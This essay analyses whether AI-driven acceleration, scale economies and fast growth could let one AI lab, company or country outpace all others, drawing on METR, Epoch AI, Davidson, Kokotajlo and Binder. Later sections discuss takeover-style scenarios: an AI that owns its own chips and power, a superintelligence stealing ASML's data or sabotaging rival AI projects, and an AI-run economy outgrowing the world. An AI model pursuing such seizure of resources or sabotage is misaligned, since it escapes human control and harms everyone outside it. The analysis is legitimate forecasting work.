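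These statements may be compatible. AI can contribute a great deal to the next model without making the whole process much faster, particularly if the slowest step still needs people or chips. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview. And a company has reasons to sound more confident in a newspaper than in a safety report.

If Anthropic were moving at 1.9 times the old pace while a competitor stayed at the old pace, the competitor would fall almost eleven months further behind every year. On Kokotajlo's figures, that gap would soon be decisive. But Google might be on the same path as Anthropic, a few months behind. The difference between them in autumn 2026 would then show only that Anthropic had sped up first, like the first of the identical cars to reach the ramp. Comparing the two companies at a single point in time isn't enough to tell which case is true.

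### What labs keep to themselves

Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is a small example of what Kokotajlo predicted in 2019, that leading companies would "go quiet" early in such a period.

Developers can sell access to a model without revealing how they made it, so the need for money hasn't forced them to share as much as critics of that argument expected. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. Revenue pays for computing power, so a developer that sells access can strengthen its research while keeping its methods secret.

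Public releases also understate what the labs can do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that with released models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz also quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times the computing power that outside users do.

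Release dates can hide a lead. Suppose one lab reaches some level of capability in January and tests its model until July before releasing it. A rival reaches the same level in May and also releases in July. Outsiders would see a tie, although the first lab was four months ahead. If capability doubled every two months, the first lab would be four times as capable as its rival.

### Measurements that would settle the question

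The most useful data would be the dates when each developer first reached a given capability level internally. Developers could give these dates in confidence to an outside evaluator, who could publish only the gaps between them. If progress sped up and the gaps stayed the same length, capability leads would be growing. If the gaps shrank in proportion to the doubling time, shared discoveries would be keeping those leads from growing.

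A longer series of internal scores would help show whether the loop is speeding up. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting several curves to the same scores, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and curves that steepen continuously. A single bend would be consistent with a one-time gain from better tools. If returns are above 1, the curve should keep steepening even when a developer adds no chips or staff.

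Developers could directly measure how much chips limit AI research. They could keep the computing power for experiments fixed, run ten or a hundred times as many AI research agents, and see how much faster the results improve. By Cotra's square-root formula, a hundred times as much labour should make research ten times as fast. A much smaller gain would mean that chips limit research more than the formula assumes.

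Epoch AI's discovery test could also measure how long a secret stays valuable. A rival's agents could try to rediscover a technique that a developer has kept to itself, rather than a published one. If they succeeded within weeks, keeping techniques secret would give the leader little protection. If they failed for a year, even a company that made only a modest share of the world's discoveries might build a lasting lead.

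## Whether chips, data centres and users favour a single supplier

Even without secret discoveries, an AI developer could beat its rivals on cost, because chips, data centres and trained models all tend to cost less per unit as output grows. If those savings continued without limit, the largest supplier could drive all the others out of the market by undercutting them.

### Training once and serving many

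Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a foundation model into three parts. Pre-training, in which the model first learns from huge amounts of text, costs the same however many people later use the model. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular job, such as coding or health advice, and adds a smaller fixed cost for each job. Answering each request costs little, though the total grows with use.

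Suppose a developer spends $50 a year serving each user. The table shows its average cost per user at two levels of development spending.

| Users | Average cost if development costs $10 billion a year | If it costs $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $150 | $450 |
| 250 million | $90 | $210 |
| 1 billion | $60 | $90 |
| 2 billion | $55 | $70 |

In the middle column, suppliers get nearly all the savings by the time they reach a billion users. A supplier with two billion users has a cost advantage of only $5 per user over one with half as many, which the smaller one could offset with a slightly better product. When economies of scale level off like this, several large suppliers tend to survive. But developers choose how much to spend on training. If customers insist on the best model and the leader raises its training budget to $40 billion, its rivals have to follow, and the cost gap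 between the two largest suppliers grows to $20 per user.

Anthropic's accounts show that much of its cost is fixed. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.28 billion, spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, and spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. The $9.7 billion may include the cost of serving, because otherwise it is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing. Even if it does, development cost about three times as much as serving. Revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while the cost of serving had little more than doubled, so that cost fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15.

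### Why the number might stop at three

A monopoly's profits attract competitors. In a standard textbook model, identical firms decide how much capacity to build, and the price settles where customers buy all of it. If demand is a straight line and a monopolist would earn M before paying for development, each of N firms earns

4M / (N + 1)²

Let M be $50 billion a year and development cost $10 billion.

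| Suppliers | Each earns before development costs | Each earns after them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| 2 | $22.2 billion | $12.2 billion |
| 3 | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 4 | $8 billion | −$2 billion |

A second and a third firm would enter this market, but a fourth would lose money, so the market would settle at three firms. A monopoly would be safe from competitors only if development cost more than $22.2 billion, which is four ninths of what the monopolist earned.

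Rising training costs therefore push towards monopoly unless the market grows too. If development costs rose to $40 billion and M stayed at $50 billion, only one firm could survive. If M also quadrupled, there would again be room for three. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would rise faster. Anthropic's revenue was well ahead of its spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that the ratio of revenue to this spending then fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third.

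The model also assumes that the firms don't start a price war. If rivals sold the same product and kept undercutting each other, the price would fall to the cost of serving a user, leaving even two firms with nothing to cover development. Korinek and Vipra saw signs of this in 2024, when prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They noted that many digital platforms lost money for years before a shake-out left one or a few of them with large profits.

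A shortage of chips makes such a price war less likely, because a supplier gains little by undercutting a rival if it can't serve the rival's customers. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year. If chips became plentiful, price competition could become much harsher.

### Chips and the machines that make them

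Chip-makers learn from experience, and economists often describe the result with a learning curve:

cost of the nth unit = c·n^(−b)

Here c is the cost of the first unit and b sets how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of total past output lowers the cost by the same percentage. If that is 20 percent, a producer that has made four times as many chips as its rival can make the next one for 36 percent less. This advantage stays the same when both grow at the same rate, and increases only if the leader uses its lower costs to take sales from the follower. Each new generation of chips also makes some of the old experience obsolete, which gives the follower another chance to catch up.

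A factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and few companies get enough orders to keep one busy. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that in early 2024 Nvidia supplied 98 percent of data-centre graphics processors, the chips most developers used for AI. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only commercial source of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.

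Some of Nvidia's customers have begun to design their own chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. This makes Google less dependent on Nvidia, but TSMC makes both companies' chips.

A near-monopoly in chips does not by itself give one AI developer an advantage. Nvidia has sold to all the leading developers, and according to Epoch AI, Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It would lose a lot of revenue by serving only one of them. Competition among developers would be in more danger if a chip-maker merged with one of its customers, or if a government that controlled the chip supply decided who could buy.

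### What users bring

Korinek and Vipra ask whether AI could follow the path of search engines and social networks, where one or a few companies came to dominate after years of competition. They identify four causes: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data from users, and users' reluctance to switch.

Network effects are much weaker for AI models than for social networks. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a letter gains almost nothing when a neighbour starts using the same one. Data can help a developer improve its model, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider it the main source of better quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the follower if each extra piece adds much less than the one before. For example, if quality grows with the logarithm of the number of users, an extra million users improve a model that has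 10 million users about ten times as much as one that has 100 million.

Complementary products can tie users more firmly to a supplier. Google and Microsoft have built AI into their office software, and outside developers have made more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT. A company that has connected its files, staff and customer service to one supplier's tools may stay even when a competitor offers a slightly better model.

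Users probably matter most for their revenue, which pays for the next model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic used this growth to secure far more computing power. Revenue can keep funding new models this way only while customers stay. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. By October the company had promised cloud providers at least $475 billion, but as of June it had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales.

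### Arthur's model of lock-in

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall observed that when several firms' costs fall as they grow, the one that gets a good start eventually prevails. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how chance can decide which one gets that start.

In Arthur's model, two technologies compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable with every buyer who has already adopted it. A buyer who prefers B will choose A anyway once

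A's lead in adopters > value of the buyer's preference for B / value that each adopter adds

Suppose buyers choose whichever of two technologies they naturally prefer, unless the other is at least 50 adopters ahead. Until one reaches that lead, each purchase moves the lead up or down by one at random, like a coin toss. On average, it takes 2,500 buyers for one technology to get 50 ahead. The two then have about 51 and 49 percent of the market, but every later buyer chooses the leader. A technology that happens to get ten buyers ahead early on has a 60 percent chance of winning.

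The outcome depends on how much each buyer adds to a technology's value. If each added only a tenth as much, a technology would need a lead of about 500 buyers, and reaching that lead would take 250,000 buyers on average. Weaker network effects therefore delay lock-in much more than proportionally.

The winner doesn't have to be the better technology. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) applies an earlier version of the model to the history of the car, and suggests that steam engines might have matched petrol engines with equal development. Petrol engines gained a small lead in the late 1890s, when one or two designs were temporarily better, and manufacturers then improved them much further. Once a technology has locked in, a small subsidy for its competitor has no effect, while a very large one may just give the competitor the monopoly.

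Lock-in on this scale requires both technologies to be open to everyone, so that no owner can lower the price to attract early buyers. Each buyer must choose once, without waiting to see which technology wins, and never switch. The gains from further adoption must also keep growing, since Arthur found that two technologies can share the market if those gains level off.

AI models meet few of these conditions. Their owners set prices, and customers can choose again whenever a better model comes out. Chip software comes closer to meeting them. Programmers have written a great deal of code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another company's chips takes work. Each new program for CUDA gives the next programmer another reason to use the platform.

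### Market shares and computing power by 2026

In late 2024, a newcomer with enough money could still catch up quickly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's company xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

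OpenAI's early lead in sales did not last either. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which both relied on GPT-4, received 69 percent of all spending on generative AI, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. By July 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel 2026) put the combined annual revenue rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues 2026) put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion. The market had nevertheless become more concentrated at the top than the number of capable developers suggests.

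Computing power is harder to measure, because developers rent much of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five developers was using at the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The shares in the last column are calculated from the central estimates.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
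|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the results. Here the sum is 0.22, the same as for about four and a half firms of equal size. The ranges are too wide to tell whether OpenAI or Google had the larger share.

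In 2026, a follower also increased its spending faster than the leader. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their capital spending has roughly quadrupled since GPT-4 was released, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

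The leading developers could still take a much larger share of the world's AI computing power. The five in the table together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. They would use about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and it would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth.

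The number of serious competitors might fall if some rent their computing power to others. After its rapid rise, SpaceXAI agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year, though it kept the chips and planned to expand.

### Cheaper ways to keep up

A developer can usually match last year's best model for much less than that model originally cost. OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in the 20 months after GPT-4's release. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns to computing power will bring the capabilities of small and large developers closer together.

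Suppose a model's avoidable error is inversely proportional to the tenth root of the computing power used to build it. A developer with 100 times as much computing power as its rival then has 37 percent less error. If the rival's error is 1, the gap is 0.37. After both increase their computing power a thousandfold, the errors are 0.50 and 0.32, so the gap has halved even though the leader still has 100 times as much computing power.

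A small difference in error rate can matter a lot on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. As AIs take on longer jobs, customers may keep paying for the leader's small advantage.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leader can charge for older abilities. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. In July, the investor Tunguz found that a typical leading open model cost about 15 percent less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 percent less. Some companies have good reasons to give models away. Meta earned its money from advertising, so releasing its early models didn't undercut its main business. But open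 models could fall further behind if training costs grew faster than their makers' willingness to pay.

### Customers and suppliers with several partners

Large customers have the money and the motive to compare suppliers. By September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Sacra. They supplied 74 percent of its revenue, or about $2.2 million each on average. A company that spends this much can afford to test a competitor's model and send each kind of work to whichever supplier does it best. Anthropic has responded by offering lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend for several years, which would make them harder for competitors to win over.

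Cloud providers also serve competing AI developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft host models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google therefore earns money from developers that compete with its Gemini models. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could strangle it. That danger has receded because OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon.

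A cloud provider could quickly stop renting chips to competing AI developers if it came to think that its own AI would be worth more than all the rent they pay. A developer that owns few chips would then lose much of its computing capacity, however good its models were.

### Antitrust and national industries

Governments can keep a market competitive even when its economics favour a single supplier. Korinek and Vipra suggest making it easier for users to switch, requiring developers to share some data or research, and reviewing partnerships that work like mergers. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence, without formally buying the company. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union jointly raised concerns about competition in AI that year. But a government might hesitate to weaken its country's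 leading AI company while a foreign competitor was close behind.

Governments also pay for domestic suppliers. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion for chips under an American law, a €43 billion European programme, and a Chinese state fund worth $47.5 billion. In the cost table, when development costs $10 billion, a national supplier with 100 million users pays $150 per user, while a global leader with a billion users pays $60. A subsidy of $9 billion a year would close the gap, and a large country could afford that if it valued independence highly.

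In 2026, Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, argued that the AI industry may become more fragmented. It expects countries to spend more on military AI and on technology they control, as they lose confidence in foreign suppliers and AI companies work more closely with armed forces. It adds that a fall in AI share prices could shift investment towards cheaper, open models. Chatham House calls its forecast speculative, and much of it concerns the use of AI rather than the most capable models. A country could have successful makers of military drones and office assistants and still depend on foreign chips.

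### Competitors without customers

An AI that controlled its own data centres, power plants and chip factories wouldn't need to sell anything. It would no longer benefit from users' habits, office software and subscription revenue, and it would no longer face the competition that exists because customers divide their orders and regulators block mergers.

The advantage of training once and running many copies would remain. Epoch AI points out that twice the computing power allows twice as many copies, and that a developer can also use the extra power to train a better model for all of them. If it divides its computing power C between training and running copies in fixed proportions, and each copy's productivity grows with C^α, total output grows with

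C^(1+α)

At α = 0.2, an AI with four times its rival's computing power produces 5.3 times as much. If it could turn that output into chips at a constant price, p in the growth test would be 1 + α, and a value above 1 would widen its lead. But chip prices would probably rise as it tried to buy more than the factories could make.

Chip-making might favour large AIs even more strongly than it favours large companies. A small developer can buy chips from the same factories as a large one, but a small AI whose rivals refused to trade might have to build a whole supply chain. If it couldn't, it would survive only until its hardware wore out. But if one AI controlled the lithography machines and another the chip factories, neither could replace its hardware without the other, so both would have a reason to keep trading.

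High costs alone would not drive out an AI that had its own electricity and chips. If it were inefficient, it would run fewer copies, but it could survive until somebody attacked it, as Shah said of inefficient countries.

People might lose their influence before AIs became fully independent. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team argues that governments have always needed human workers, soldiers and taxpayers, but might stop needing them if data centres supplied their revenue and machines served as their armies. Such a government could support one AI regardless of what customers wanted. Until then, developers depend on sales to pay for chips, so each AI's strength at the start of such a contest will depend largely on the market. With the computing power that developers were using at the end of 2025, OpenAI's AI would have started with the largest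 share of the five, but any two of the next three could together have had more.

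## Whether the largest economy can outgrow all the others

A country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without fighting anyone if AI made its economy grow until all the others were tiny in comparison. In an August 2025 analysis for Forethought that left war aside, Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology.

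### How a lead in output could widen

Today, a country that keeps building factories eventually runs short of people to staff them. Davidson expects AGI and capable robots to remove this limit, because an economy could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would become superexponential. He illustrates this with a hyperbolic formula for a country's output Y at time t:

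Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Here Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is a constant that all countries share. Output equals Y₀ divided by a number that starts at 1 and falls towards zero, and it falls faster for a larger economy. This is the growth test with an exponent of 2, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the percentage rate.

The leader can come to dominate even if growth never approaches infinity. If one country's output is 50 percent larger than another's and both grow at 3 percent a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the follower stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the follower's.

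### Trade and the 50 percent threshold

Davidson argues that the larger trading bloc would pull ahead, even if the largest country were outside it, because countries that trade help each other grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, it would compete with an economy three times its size. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output.

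The table applies his formula to a leader and a bloc containing everyone else.

| Leader's starting share | Its share when the larger side has grown 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 51% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 72% | 94% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A bare majority would be a fragile advantage, because the bloc with 51 percent would lose if its k were only 5 percent lower than its rivals'.

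Davidson uses the industrial revolution to show that AI might lift one country above half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 72 percent of the total. The same increase would give China two thirds. But Britain's gain took four centuries and started from a very small base. It shows that a technological lead can greatly raise a country's share, but no country has used one to reach half.

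An alliance might not need such a rise. Davidson's rough figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent. That is a narrow majority, which the alliance would lose if Canada left.

### Foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. It would recover in about 19 months if its output doubled every year, or in about seven weeks if it doubled every month. The leader could also reduce its dependence on other countries gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling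 ahead.

This answer depends on both sides losing the same share of their production. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of its production while the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would end up equal. The country that leads in AI might well lose a larger share, since it would depend most on advanced chips.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds technological diffusion the hardest objection to answer. Copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with techniques from American companies. OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. A country that sells robots or chips can't easily stop buyers from taking them apart.

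Trade would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States, and AI companies could earn a great deal by putting them to use. An American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build better robots. Those robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If several AI companies competed for the German factory's business, its owners might keep most of the profit.

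Each such sale would make the American seller richer but also teach other countries how to make the product. For the United States to outgrow them, its government would have to ban sales that raise national income. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do this, especially if obedient AIs ran the government and economy for it. An alliance might also ban such sales to outgrow authoritarian countries, by extending today's export controls on chips. He is less certain about diffusion than about any other part of the argument.

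Economies that are behind might also find it harder to catch up than they did in the past. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, the economist Phil Trammell discusses why poor countries could stop catching up with rich ones. Poor countries have attracted factories partly because their workers cost less, and this advantage would disappear if robots cost about the same everywhere.

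### Whether AIs would stop leaks and spying

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson in the comments on the essay. He repeated his 2019 argument that leaks and spying wouldn't speed up along with research, and thought reverse engineering wouldn't either. If one country's progress became 100 times faster, its competitors would still need months or years to copy a product, which would be obsolete by then. Once AIs did all the sensitive work, there would be no employees to bribe and no jobs for human spies to take. He thought AIs would be easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people.

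Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline sharply, but thought that products on sale and published results usually spread more technology than either. He also saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since whoever copies a technology starts with clues the inventor lacked.

Kokotajlo and Davidson had been imagining different situations. Kokotajlo assumed that only one country had superintelligence, but he accepted that copying might also become almost 100 times faster if Germany, France and Brazil had similar AIs. Davidson assumed that other countries could buy good AI or were close to building it, but he accepted that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. A German company with AI that far behind might well be unable to copy American products in time.

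The remaining disagreement was about timing. Davidson expected software improvements to slow eventually, letting other countries get equally good AI while factories were still multiplying. Kokotajlo expected the growth in software and in factories to overlap, so that the leader would already own most of the useful factories by the time others caught up. He thought China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

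They also disagreed about companies such as ASML. Davidson thought ASML could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for the runner-up. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligence to overcome a refusal by buying ASML, stealing its data or paying its suppliers more. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep secrets on computers with no internet connection and in employees' heads. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage other AI projects, leaving ASML with nobody else to wait for.

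### A precedent for breaking away

Suppose 100 people each control 1 percent of world output. By Davidson's argument, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the winners could then do the same to the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, just as a far-sighted AI might refuse to help destroy a rival that protects it.

Davidson doubts that this would stop a determined bloc. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He thinks a shared ideology and the power of governments are stronger barriers to a split. A smaller faction might be unable to replace the ideology, and if one country outgrew the world, its government could stop half of its economy from breaking away.

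### Whether one company could do it

Davidson also considers a single company that automates AI research first and gains a temporary monopoly on the best AI. To produce more than everyone else combined, it would also need most of the world's machines, factories and other physical capital. He values all such capital at about $400 trillion, far too much for any company to buy.

The company would have to build capital that makes more of itself. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled this every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, which would be more than everyone else had if their stock hardly grew. But Davidson expected physical capital to take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that pace, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to overtake the rest.

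He later decided that he had chosen the wrong moment for this estimate. A company's monopoly on the best AI might last until its rapid software progress ran out, so the estimate should be of how fast its factories could double with the much better AI it would have by then. This made the company's success more plausible, though in the comments he said he would still bet against it. The doublings wouldn't all have to take a month, because the company would still finish in about nine months if the first took a little over two months and the pace doubled with every eightfold increase in capital.

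The company's own government might intervene before the company got that far. But a company is usually better coordinated than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help its competitors catch up.

### How fast factories can copy themselves

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He used American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. For example, making steel takes ore and electricity, and making machinery takes steel. He added data on the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

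With the production methods of 2017, output could double about once a year. Robots and computer chips would make up only a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

Machines take time to build and install, and this matters more as growth speeds up. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* explains why with a simple economy in which capital produces α times its own value each year and new capital takes a time τ to come into use. The growth rate g is then the solution of

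g = α·e^(−g·τ)

The table gives the doubling times for three values of α.

| Capital produces its own value | No delay | Three-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times a year | 10 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 8 times a year | 1 month | 2.4 months | 3.5 months |
| 80 times a year | 3 days | 0.9 months | 1.5 months |

With a three-month delay, machines would have to become almost 100 times as productive for the economy to double every month. Davidson's company would therefore need much better machines, much faster construction, or both.

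Binder thinks that existing or older methods could cut the economy's doubling time to between four and eight months. Automated companies wouldn't need offices or payroll departments. They could build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. They could also return to older methods that used more workers and less machinery, because robot workers would be cheap. Much faster growth would require new technology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings. They describe three stages: AIs first direct human workers, then run robots that reproduce themselves, and finally build things atom by atom.

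Binder expects growth to be slower at first, with the economy's total output taking several years to double, because robots and the tools for making them are scarce. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot production has doubled about every three years on average. A shortage of precision reducers, the gear units in robot joints, currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. Binder's forecast of tens of millions of robots a year would require at least 20 times as many of these parts.

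Raw materials probably matter less. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, Binder finds that a fourfold larger economy would largely exhaust the world's oil, but that an economy running on solar or nuclear power could still double about every two years. Binder doubted some readers' view that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because chips make up a small part of the equipment the economy would need, though he hadn't studied chip production in detail.

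### Fast growth without a widening lead

Annual doubling would transform the world, but it would not by itself keep increasing the leader's share of the world economy. Binder's model holds technology fixed, and once the economy has shifted to making machines, it doubles at the same pace whatever its size. This is an exponent of 1 in the growth test, so shares stay constant. For the leader's share to keep rising, larger economies must also develop better technology, and others may be able to copy it.

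A head start would still increase a country's share of world output. Binder notes that if output doubled annually, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal one. A country with a quarter of world output needs to triple in size relative to the others to match them. This would take a head start of 19 months with annual doubling, or just over six months with doubling every four months. To reach 90 percent, the country would need to grow 27-fold relative to the others, which would take a head start three times as long. The ratio would then hold steady until the leader reached physical limits. Davidson says followers would catch up at that point unless the leader had already claimed resources in space.

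### Economists' doubts

Most economists don't expect growth like this. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a White House paper from January 2026, collects estimates of how much AI will add to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, expects AI to add 0.9 to 1.6 percent to American GDP over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7 percent worldwide over the same period, and one paper from the Bank for International Settlements puts the American gain at 20 to 45 percent. These are one-time additions, so even the highest is far below one doubling.

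All these estimates assume that AI will replace only some human work. The paper also cites a 2001 analysis by Robin Hanson in which machines can do every task and the economy grows 45 percent a year, doubling in a little under two years. The Council excludes that possibility from its own forecast. Binder therefore sees the low estimates mainly as predictions that full automation won't happen. He thinks Acemoglu's estimate in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 level for a decade.

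Economists have a stronger objection if a few tasks remain that only people can do. Binder answers that if people were still needed for one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that they could all learn the remaining task, and growth would slow much sooner if that task took a rare skill.

Physical output and GDP could also diverge. If robots made cars almost free, people might spend most of their money on live music or childcare, and GDP might grow slowly while factories multiplied. This would weaken forecasts of rapid GDP growth more than the argument about power, since factories can make weapons even if GDP grows slowly. Demand might limit growth too, because people can use only so many cars. But governments that feared each other could keep ordering weapons. Forethought's *How fast is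 post-AGI growth?* includes Binder's argument that competition would make any restraint on growth unstable.

### Divergence between countries so far

The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause another "Great Divergence", when industrialising countries grew faster than the rest. Over the past 25 years, by contrast, many poorer countries have grown faster than the richest ones.

Investment in AI is already very uneven between countries. In 2024, private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States and $9 billion in China, although Chinese public spending was an estimated $56 billion in 2025. In May 2025, the United States had about 74 percent of the computing power in known AI clusters, though the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

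AI abilities and use are much more widely spread. The Council cites a Microsoft finding that seven countries had a model in the top 200, and that the best model from Israel, which came last of the seven, was only 11 months behind the best American one. The United States accounted for only 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT. So far, countries other than the leader have had access to good AI, as Davidson assumed. But an 11-month gap could be decisive if progress became much faster.

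American policy has also worked against the isolation that outgrowing the world would require. The Council presents technology exports as a way to secure American dominance, and it praises Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. These policies could help the United States build a bloc with more than half of world output, but they would also spread American technology within that bloc.

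### When the growing economy belongs to an AI

An AI that ran its own economy would have no citizens to feed or house, so it could reinvest almost everything. Binder calculates that an economy would double about every 12 months if it reinvested all its output, but every 20 months if it reinvested half. After ten years, the first economy would have grown 16 times as much as the second. An AI that reinvested everything and started with 1 percent of world output would pass half after about 17 years, even without superexponential growth. Governments could respond by cutting their citizens' consumption. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and they could have one if they were able to force such cuts.

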